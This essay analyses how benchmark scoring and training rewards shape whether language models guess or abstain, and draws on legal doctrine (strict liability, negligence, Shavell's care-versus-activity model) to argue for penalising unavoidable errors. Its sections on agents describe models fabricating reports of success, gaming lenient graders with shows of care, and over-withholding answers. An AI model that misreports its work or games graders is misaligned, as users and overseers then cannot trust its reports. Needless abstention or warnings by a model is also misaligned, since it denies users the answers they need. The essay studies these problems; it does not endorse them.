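Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gets 20 more questions right in every hundred and about 20 more wrong. Which is more useful depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a penalty of 9, Argon and Carbon would still score above zero, while both Claude models would score far below it. So some current models are cautious enough to score better than always abstaining at a penalty where all four models in the SimpleQA test scored worse, though the current models answered different questions and were not told the penalty.

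Not all of the newest models have become more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave hallucination rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate had been 50 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model, after Claude Fable 5.2, so higher accuracy evidently does not make a model more likely to decline to answer when it lacks a fact.

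Models with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B.

Wrong answer keys matter more for cautious models, because these models make few errors of their own. Argon's rate was 15 per cent on the older version of the test and 4 per cent on the new one. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous and erroneous questions, removed easy ones and added others. Some of Argon's correct answers may have been marked wrong on the older version, but the other changes could also have lowered its rate, and GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed.

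### An index that penalises errors unevenly

Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index that developers and customers can use to compare models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 per cent. Guessing can therefore lower a model's place in a prominent ranking, whereas it isn't penalised in the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed.

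The strength of this penalty depends on the model. If a model gets a share a of the questions right and has a hallucination rate h, answering one more question raises its combined score only if the chance of being right exceeds

1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h)

The threshold is about 50 per cent for Argon, 58 per cent for Carbon and 84 per cent for Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.1 it is about 100 per cent, so replacing an abstention with an answer that is certain to be right would barely change the score. Suppose a model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and abstains on 100. Its hallucination rate is 220/320, or 68.8 per cent. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, the rate rises to 220/319, or 69.0 per cent, because there is one fewer abstention in the denominator and the number of wrong answers stays the same. The loss from the higher rate cancels the gain in accuracy.

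The net score does not have this quirk, because its threshold is always 50 per cent.

### What the scores reveal about training

The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini resembles the difference between models trained with right-or-wrong rewards and those trained with three-way rewards. OpenAI could have changed the reward for abstaining, but supervised examples of abstention, a different mixture of questions or a check for agreement between answers could also explain the difference. The two models differ in many other ways too, so someone who sees only their answers can't tell which change was responsible.

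A developer's stated policy is also a poor guide to what its models do. As Kalai and colleagues note, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra still gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to most of the questions it didn't get right. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, and a model that treats the difference as tiny will guess almost as often as one that treats the two as equal.

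The tendency to guess also does not seem to be a lasting feature of any company's models. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions to accuracy. The best net score was only 4.8. By autumn 2026, Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates among the leaders, and Anthropic's Fable models stood out for accuracy.

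On the older test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2 per cent of questions right, compared with 65.4 per cent for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. The newer model abstained less, and its right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so its net score stayed level.

Google's models moved the other way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon was 5 points less accurate on the older test than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and attributed part of Argon's better overall performance to fewer hallucinations. This looks like a deliberate trade of some right answers for fewer wrong ones. Argon could also have learned fewer of the facts. Only forcing it to answer, as with GPT-5-mini, would show how many of the questions it declined it could have answered correctly.

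### Agents and tasks that cannot be done

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may find that a file is missing, a tool is broken or the instructions contradict each other. It can then report a result it never obtained, which is equivalent to inventing a birthday, or report that the task could not be done, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know".

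AA-Omniscience cannot measure this, because its questions have answers, and most agent benchmarks do not measure it either. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, scores a faulty repair the same as a reply that admits uncertainty. Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, counts only whether the finished work passes its tests. An agent that reports failure therefore scores no higher than one that submits broken work and claims it is finished.

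Designers of these benchmarks also try to remove impossible tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed faulty environments and instructions so that scores would reflect the agents' ability. But this also removes the cases in which an agent would have to admit that it cannot proceed.

Some newer tests penalise invented content. In the current version of Harvey LAB-AA, agents write legal documents from a set of case files, and graders check every document against those files. A document with a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule suggests that a document can satisfy a detailed checklist and still contain invented content.

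The opposite failure is to leave out things the agent could have reported. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, one of its coding tests, because it was more likely to omit key facts. This was hedging only if the model had found those facts.

A blind guess at a birthday is occasionally right, but when a task is impossible, a false report of success can earn a reward only if the grader fails to notice. Suppose that an accepted report earns 1 point, a rejected one earns 0, and the grader accepts 10 per cent of false reports. Fabricating success then earns 0.1 points on average, so admitting failure must earn more than 0.1 to be the better choice.

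But if an agent can get the same credit on every task, it may also give up on tasks it could have finished. A trainer can avoid this by giving the credit only on tasks known to be impossible, as Shi and colleagues did with their altered mathematics problems.

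## How does the law treat unavoidable errors, and does its reasoning apply to training?

Many people would object that penalising unavoidable errors is unfair, and that it is pointless because the penalty could not have led to the right answer. Courts and legal scholars have long dealt with both objections, because people cause harm they could not have prevented, break rules they have never heard of and make promises that become impossible to keep.

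The second objection goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham's writings on crime. According to *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), Bentham argued in 1789 that the law should use sanctions where they deter people but not where they can't, as with the insane. Bentham and the later judges and scholars were writing about people, so any comparison with training is an analogy, and it holds only where the incentives have the same structure.

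### What the law excuses

Criminal law generally excuses involuntary movements. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a set of model statutes adopted in 1962, influenced 34 later American enactments. Under the code, a person is guilty of an offence only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. The code does not count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary. However, the institute's explanatory note says that a person who loses consciousness may be liable for what they did beforehand. For example, a driver who swerves during a seizure may be liable for choosing to drive if they knew that a seizure was likely.

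A mistake of fact is a defence under the *Model Penal Code* if it rules out the state of mind the offence requires. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella believing it is their own does not intend to steal. But if negligence is enough for the offence, a negligent mistake is not a defence. The Code's test for negligence takes into account the circumstances known to the person, much as the definition of an unavoidable error takes into account what the model knew.

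The Code also excuses people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later turned out to be wrong. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is in a similar position, but penalising it can be useful because this makes the model less likely to repeat the falsehood. Reasons for excusing a person therefore do not always apply to training a model.

Courts occasionally excuse people who did not know that a rule existed. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city more than five days to register with the police. A woman named Lambert, who had been convicted of forgery, had lived there for more than seven years without registering. The trial court fined her $250, put her on probation for three years and refused to hear evidence that she had not known she had to register.

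Writing for the US Supreme Court in *Lambert v. California* (1957), Justice Douglas gave three reasons for overturning the conviction. Lambert's conduct was "wholly passive", nothing about her situation would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register, and once she learned of the duty she had no chance to comply and avoid the penalty. Four justices dissented. One of them, Felix Frankfurter, pointed out that American law had many offences that people could commit without knowing they were doing wrong, and predicted that the decision would remain an isolated exception.

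Contract law sometimes excuses people from a promise that has become impossible to keep. In 1861, concert promoters hired a London music hall for four days at £100 a day. A fire destroyed the hall before the first concert, and the promoters sued the owners for the money they had spent on advertising and preparations. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), Mr Justice Blackburn began with the general rule that people who make an unconditional promise must keep it or pay damages, even if keeping it becomes impossible. He excused the owners because both sides had assumed that the hall would still exist, which made its existence an implied condition of the contract. The excuse would not have applied if the owners had caused the fire or accepted the risk of one.

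Excusing the owners only decided who would pay for the fire, and the promoters had to bear their own losses. Similarly, excusing a model in training for fabricating a birthday does not help a user who relies on the false date.

### Hart on excuses and choice

In *Legal Responsibility and the Excuses* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that excuses in general help people control whether they are punished. If the law punishes people only for what they choose to do, they can find out in advance which conduct carries a penalty and decide whether to avoid it. Hart compared excuses to the rules that invalidate a will, contract or marriage made by mistake or under coercion, because both give effect to people's choices. Without excuses, people could be punished for accidents and would be less able to predict when the law would interfere with their lives. Douglas's concern that Lambert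 had no opportunity to avoid the penalty is much the same.

Hart also found a gap in Bentham's argument. Even if a threat has no effect on someone who breaks the law by accident, punishing that person might deter others, such as people who hope to pass off a deliberate crime as an accident. Excusing people may therefore make the law a weaker deterrent, and Hart's main reason for excusing them was fairness to the individual.

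For a model, the equivalent question is whether any reply avoids the penalty. If an error loses a point and abstaining scores 0, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday can avoid the penalty by saying "I don't know". If abstaining is scored as an error, it can avoid the penalty only by guessing correctly. Hart's reasoning would make this second penalty unfair if the model were a person. But in this case the model usually learns nothing from the question under GRPO.

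### What the law does not excuse

Under strict liability, people are responsible for a harm or an offence even if they were not at fault. The *Model Penal Code* allows this for minor offences called violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. In civil law, strict liability applies to people who keep wild animals or do unusually dangerous work, such as blasting. American courts generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon, but *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop the requirement that it be uncommon.

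Even when liability depends on fault, courts may hold people to a standard they can't meet. In 1835, an Englishman named Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him of the danger. Menlove, whose stock was insured, said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, but the stack caught fire and the fire destroyed two of his neighbour's cottages.

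Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). He thought a standard based on each person's judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held Menlove to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. According to university course notes on the case, the law can hold people to this standard even if they are incapable of meeting it. The case is a weak example of this, since Menlove had plenty of warning and could have taken the haystack down.

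An ordinary answer key also sets the same standard for every model, so a wrong date is marked wrong whether the model is large or small, and whether or not the date was in its training text. To adjust the penalty to each model's knowledge, a trainer would first have to measure that knowledge, which sampling tests can do only roughly. Tindal had a similar practical worry about measuring each defendant's judgement.

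*United States v. Park* comes closer to recognising impossibility as a defence. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and the government prosecuted both Park and the company. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

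In *United States v. Park*, Chief Justice Burger (1975) upheld Park's conviction and wrote that the law requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from managers responsible for food, but does not require what is "objectively impossible". Managers can therefore argue that they were "powerless" to prevent a violation. If they produce some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did have the power. Relying on subordinates did not make Park powerless, since he had authority over sanitation throughout the company and had been warned about similar conditions in Philadelphia in 1970.

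Burger defended this demanding standard partly by arguing that executives take their positions voluntarily. Similarly, people who keep wild animals may be unable to prevent a particular attack, but they could have chosen not to keep the animal. A model that doesn't know a birthday is in a similar position if it is allowed to abstain, because it has almost no chance of guessing the right date but can choose not to guess.

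### Why it can be useful to penalise accidents that care would not prevent

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) bases an economic argument for strict liability on the distinction between care and activity. Care is how cautiously people do something, such as how fast they drive, and activity is how much they do it, such as how many miles they drive. Under a negligence rule, people pay for an accident only if they took less care than the court requires, whereas under strict liability they pay for every accident they cause.

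In an example from Shavell's later textbook, someone owns a fierce dog, and each walk carries a risk of an accident that would cost a stranger 100. The owner can reduce the risk by taking more care.

| Care on each walk | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

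Moderate care has the lowest total cost. It is also the level courts would require under a formula the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Hand considered people negligent if they failed to take a precaution that cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents an expected harm of 5, so failing to do so is negligent. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but prevents only 2, so a careful owner would not do it.

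Even with moderate care, 10 per cent of walks end in an accident. Making the owner pay for these accidents does not lead to more care, because moderate care is the owner's cheapest choice under either rule, but it does affect how often the owner walks the dog. The table shows the total benefit of different numbers of walks and what remains after the relevant costs.

| Number of walks | Benefit to the owner | Net benefit to society, and to the owner under strict liability | Net benefit to the owner under negligence | Net benefit to the owner without liability |
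|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 34 | 54 | 60 |
| 3 | 69 | 30 | 60 | 69 |
| 4 | 71 | 19 | 59 | 71 |
| 5 | 70 | 5 | 55 | 70 |

The owner chooses two walks under strict liability, three under negligence and four without liability. The third walk is worth 9 to the owner, but it costs 3 in care and causes an expected harm of 10, so society would be better off without it. Under the negligence rule, a careful owner does not pay for the harm, so the walk seems worth taking. Without liability, the owner also takes no care, and the net benefit to society falls to 11.

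In the 1980 model, the net benefit to society is

a(x, y) − y × l(x)

where x is the level of care, y is the amount of activity, a(x, y) is the benefit to the person after subtracting the cost of care, and l(x) is the expected harm from each unit of activity. Under strict liability, people bear the harm they cause, so they do best by maximising the whole expression. Under negligence, a person who takes the required care does not pay for the harm, so it makes sense to keep going until more activity brings no further benefit. Shavell proves that strict liability is better than negligence, and negligence better than no liability, for accidents between strangers when the victims' behaviour makes no difference.

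Courts could include how much a person drives in their definition of negligence, but they would then have to decide how many miles each person should drive. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Shavell points out that people also have too little reason to take any precaution that the court's standard leaves out. For example, a court can check a driver's speed but not how often the driver looks in the mirror.

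### Answering as an activity

For a language model, care corresponds to the work that goes into an answer, such as reasoning or checking sources, and activity corresponds to how often the model answers instead of abstaining. Suppose a model has done all the useful checking it can on five questions and knows its chance of being right on each. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A strict grader deducts 1 point for every error, while a lenient one gives 0 for errors that more checking would not have prevented.

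| Chance of being right | Average score with the strict grader | Average score with the lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.90 | +0.95 |
| 80% | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| 60% | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| 30% | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| 1/365 (a blind birthday guess) | −0.99 | +0.003 |

Under the strict grader, the model does best by answering only the first three questions. Under the lenient one, it does best by answering all five, which on average adds 0.3 right answers and 1.7 wrong ones. Excusing the errors encourages guessing for the same reason a right-or-wrong reward does. The strict penalty is therefore useful because it discourages guessing, even though it can't help the model guess the right date.

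Excusing bad luck can also distort forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and a forecaster loses points according to the Brier score. If the grader waived the loss whenever the event did not happen, because nobody could have known, the forecaster would lose points only when it did happen. The best forecast would then be 100 per cent instead of 70.

Shavell's point about what courts need to know also favours the strict grader, which needs only the right answer and the size of the penalty. The lenient grader must also work out which errors the model could have avoided. If it judged this from visible signs of care, such as a long list of checks, training might teach the model to produce those signs without improving its answers.

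The argument for strict liability depends on people paying the right amount. In the dog example, if courts made the owner pay 300 for an accident that caused a loss of 100, high care would be the owner's cheapest choice, at 30 per walk including expected damages. Only the first walk would be worth more than that. Society's net benefit would be 26, compared with 34 under ordinary strict liability and 30 under negligence. An excessive penalty can therefore be worse than excusing careful people, just as too large a penalty for errors can make a model withhold useful answers.

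The case for strict penalties also depends on the harm being real, and there is no real harm when a correct answer loses marks because the answer key is wrong. It therefore covers unknown facts, chance outcomes and impossible tasks, but not wrong labels.

Victims can often prevent accidents too. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity in every case. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, but any damages the injurer pays reduce the victim's loss. A training penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't compensate users, who still bear the loss from relying on a false answer and so still have a reason to check it. In this respect the penalty resembles a tax, and Shavell notes that a tax on the injurer's activity combined with a negligence rule could give both sides the right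 incentives.

### Defensive medicine

Medicine provides some evidence that liability can cause wasteful caution. Malpractice law is mostly based on negligence, so in theory a doctor who takes the required care won't be held liable. But Shavell notes that if courts misjudge how much care people took, people may benefit from taking more care than the law requires. When doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, critics call it defensive medicine.

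The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan looked for this effect in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). They studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, and compared states that had reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages, with states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced liability lowered medical spending by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that some of the care doctors had been providing did little to help patients.

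Later evidence is mixed. In 2004, the US Congressional Budget Office reported that it had found no evidence of savings when it applied the same methods to a broader set of illnesses. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used a rule that prevents active-duty US service members from suing over care in military hospitals. Their families can sue, and so can service members treated in civilian hospitals. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients, though they described the evidence as only suggestive.

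These results support the idea that liability can produce costly caution, but the effect seems modest and may depend on the illness. They concern liability in general, so they don't show what happens when courts penalise only unavoidable harm. The doctors were cautious by doing more, which for a model would be like running unnecessary searches or adding needless warnings. Abstaining is more like turning away risky patients, which these spending figures were not designed to measure.

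### How a training penalty differs from punishment

Lambert would have been $250 poorer even if the court had fined everyone else in Los Angeles too, but in GRPO a deduction that applies to every reply has no effect.

A criminal conviction also expresses blame. Even in *Park*, where the prosecution did not have to show that the defendant knew of any wrongdoing, Burger wrote that responsibility for a violation "imports some measure of blameworthiness". A gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters, does not express blame. Training calculates it in the same way whether the model has invented a date or made a sensible forecast that turned out wrong.

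The law deters people mainly through threats, which work only if people know about them. Lambert could not comply with a rule she had never heard of. Training updates change a model's tendencies directly, so the model usually doesn't need to know the scoring rule or respond to a threat. A penalty stated in the prompt is more like a law, since the model can take it into account before it answers. Bentham's argument that punishment is pointless when no threat could have prevented the act, as with a sleepwalker, therefore does not carry over to training.

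Legal punishment also differs from training in how it affects other cases. Punishing one person deters others only if they learn of it and think the same could happen to them. A training penalty changes parameters that the model also uses to answer other questions, so penalties on hard questions can make it abstain on easy ones.

A penalty that improves behaviour may still be unfair to the person penalised. Shavell mostly leaves fairness aside, but he acknowledges in his 1980 article that moral ideas about law have, to an important extent, "a life of their own". The *Model Penal Code* reflects a similar concern. It permits liability without fault, but generally treats an offence as only a violation when the conviction rests on such liability.

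A training penalty can be unfair to a model only if models can be wronged, and neither the court cases nor Shavell's economics addresses whether they can. If they can, a penalty might be unfair even if it taught the model to abstain at the right times. Even if models can't be wronged, a penalty could harm users by teaching the model to make up answers or to withhold answers they need.
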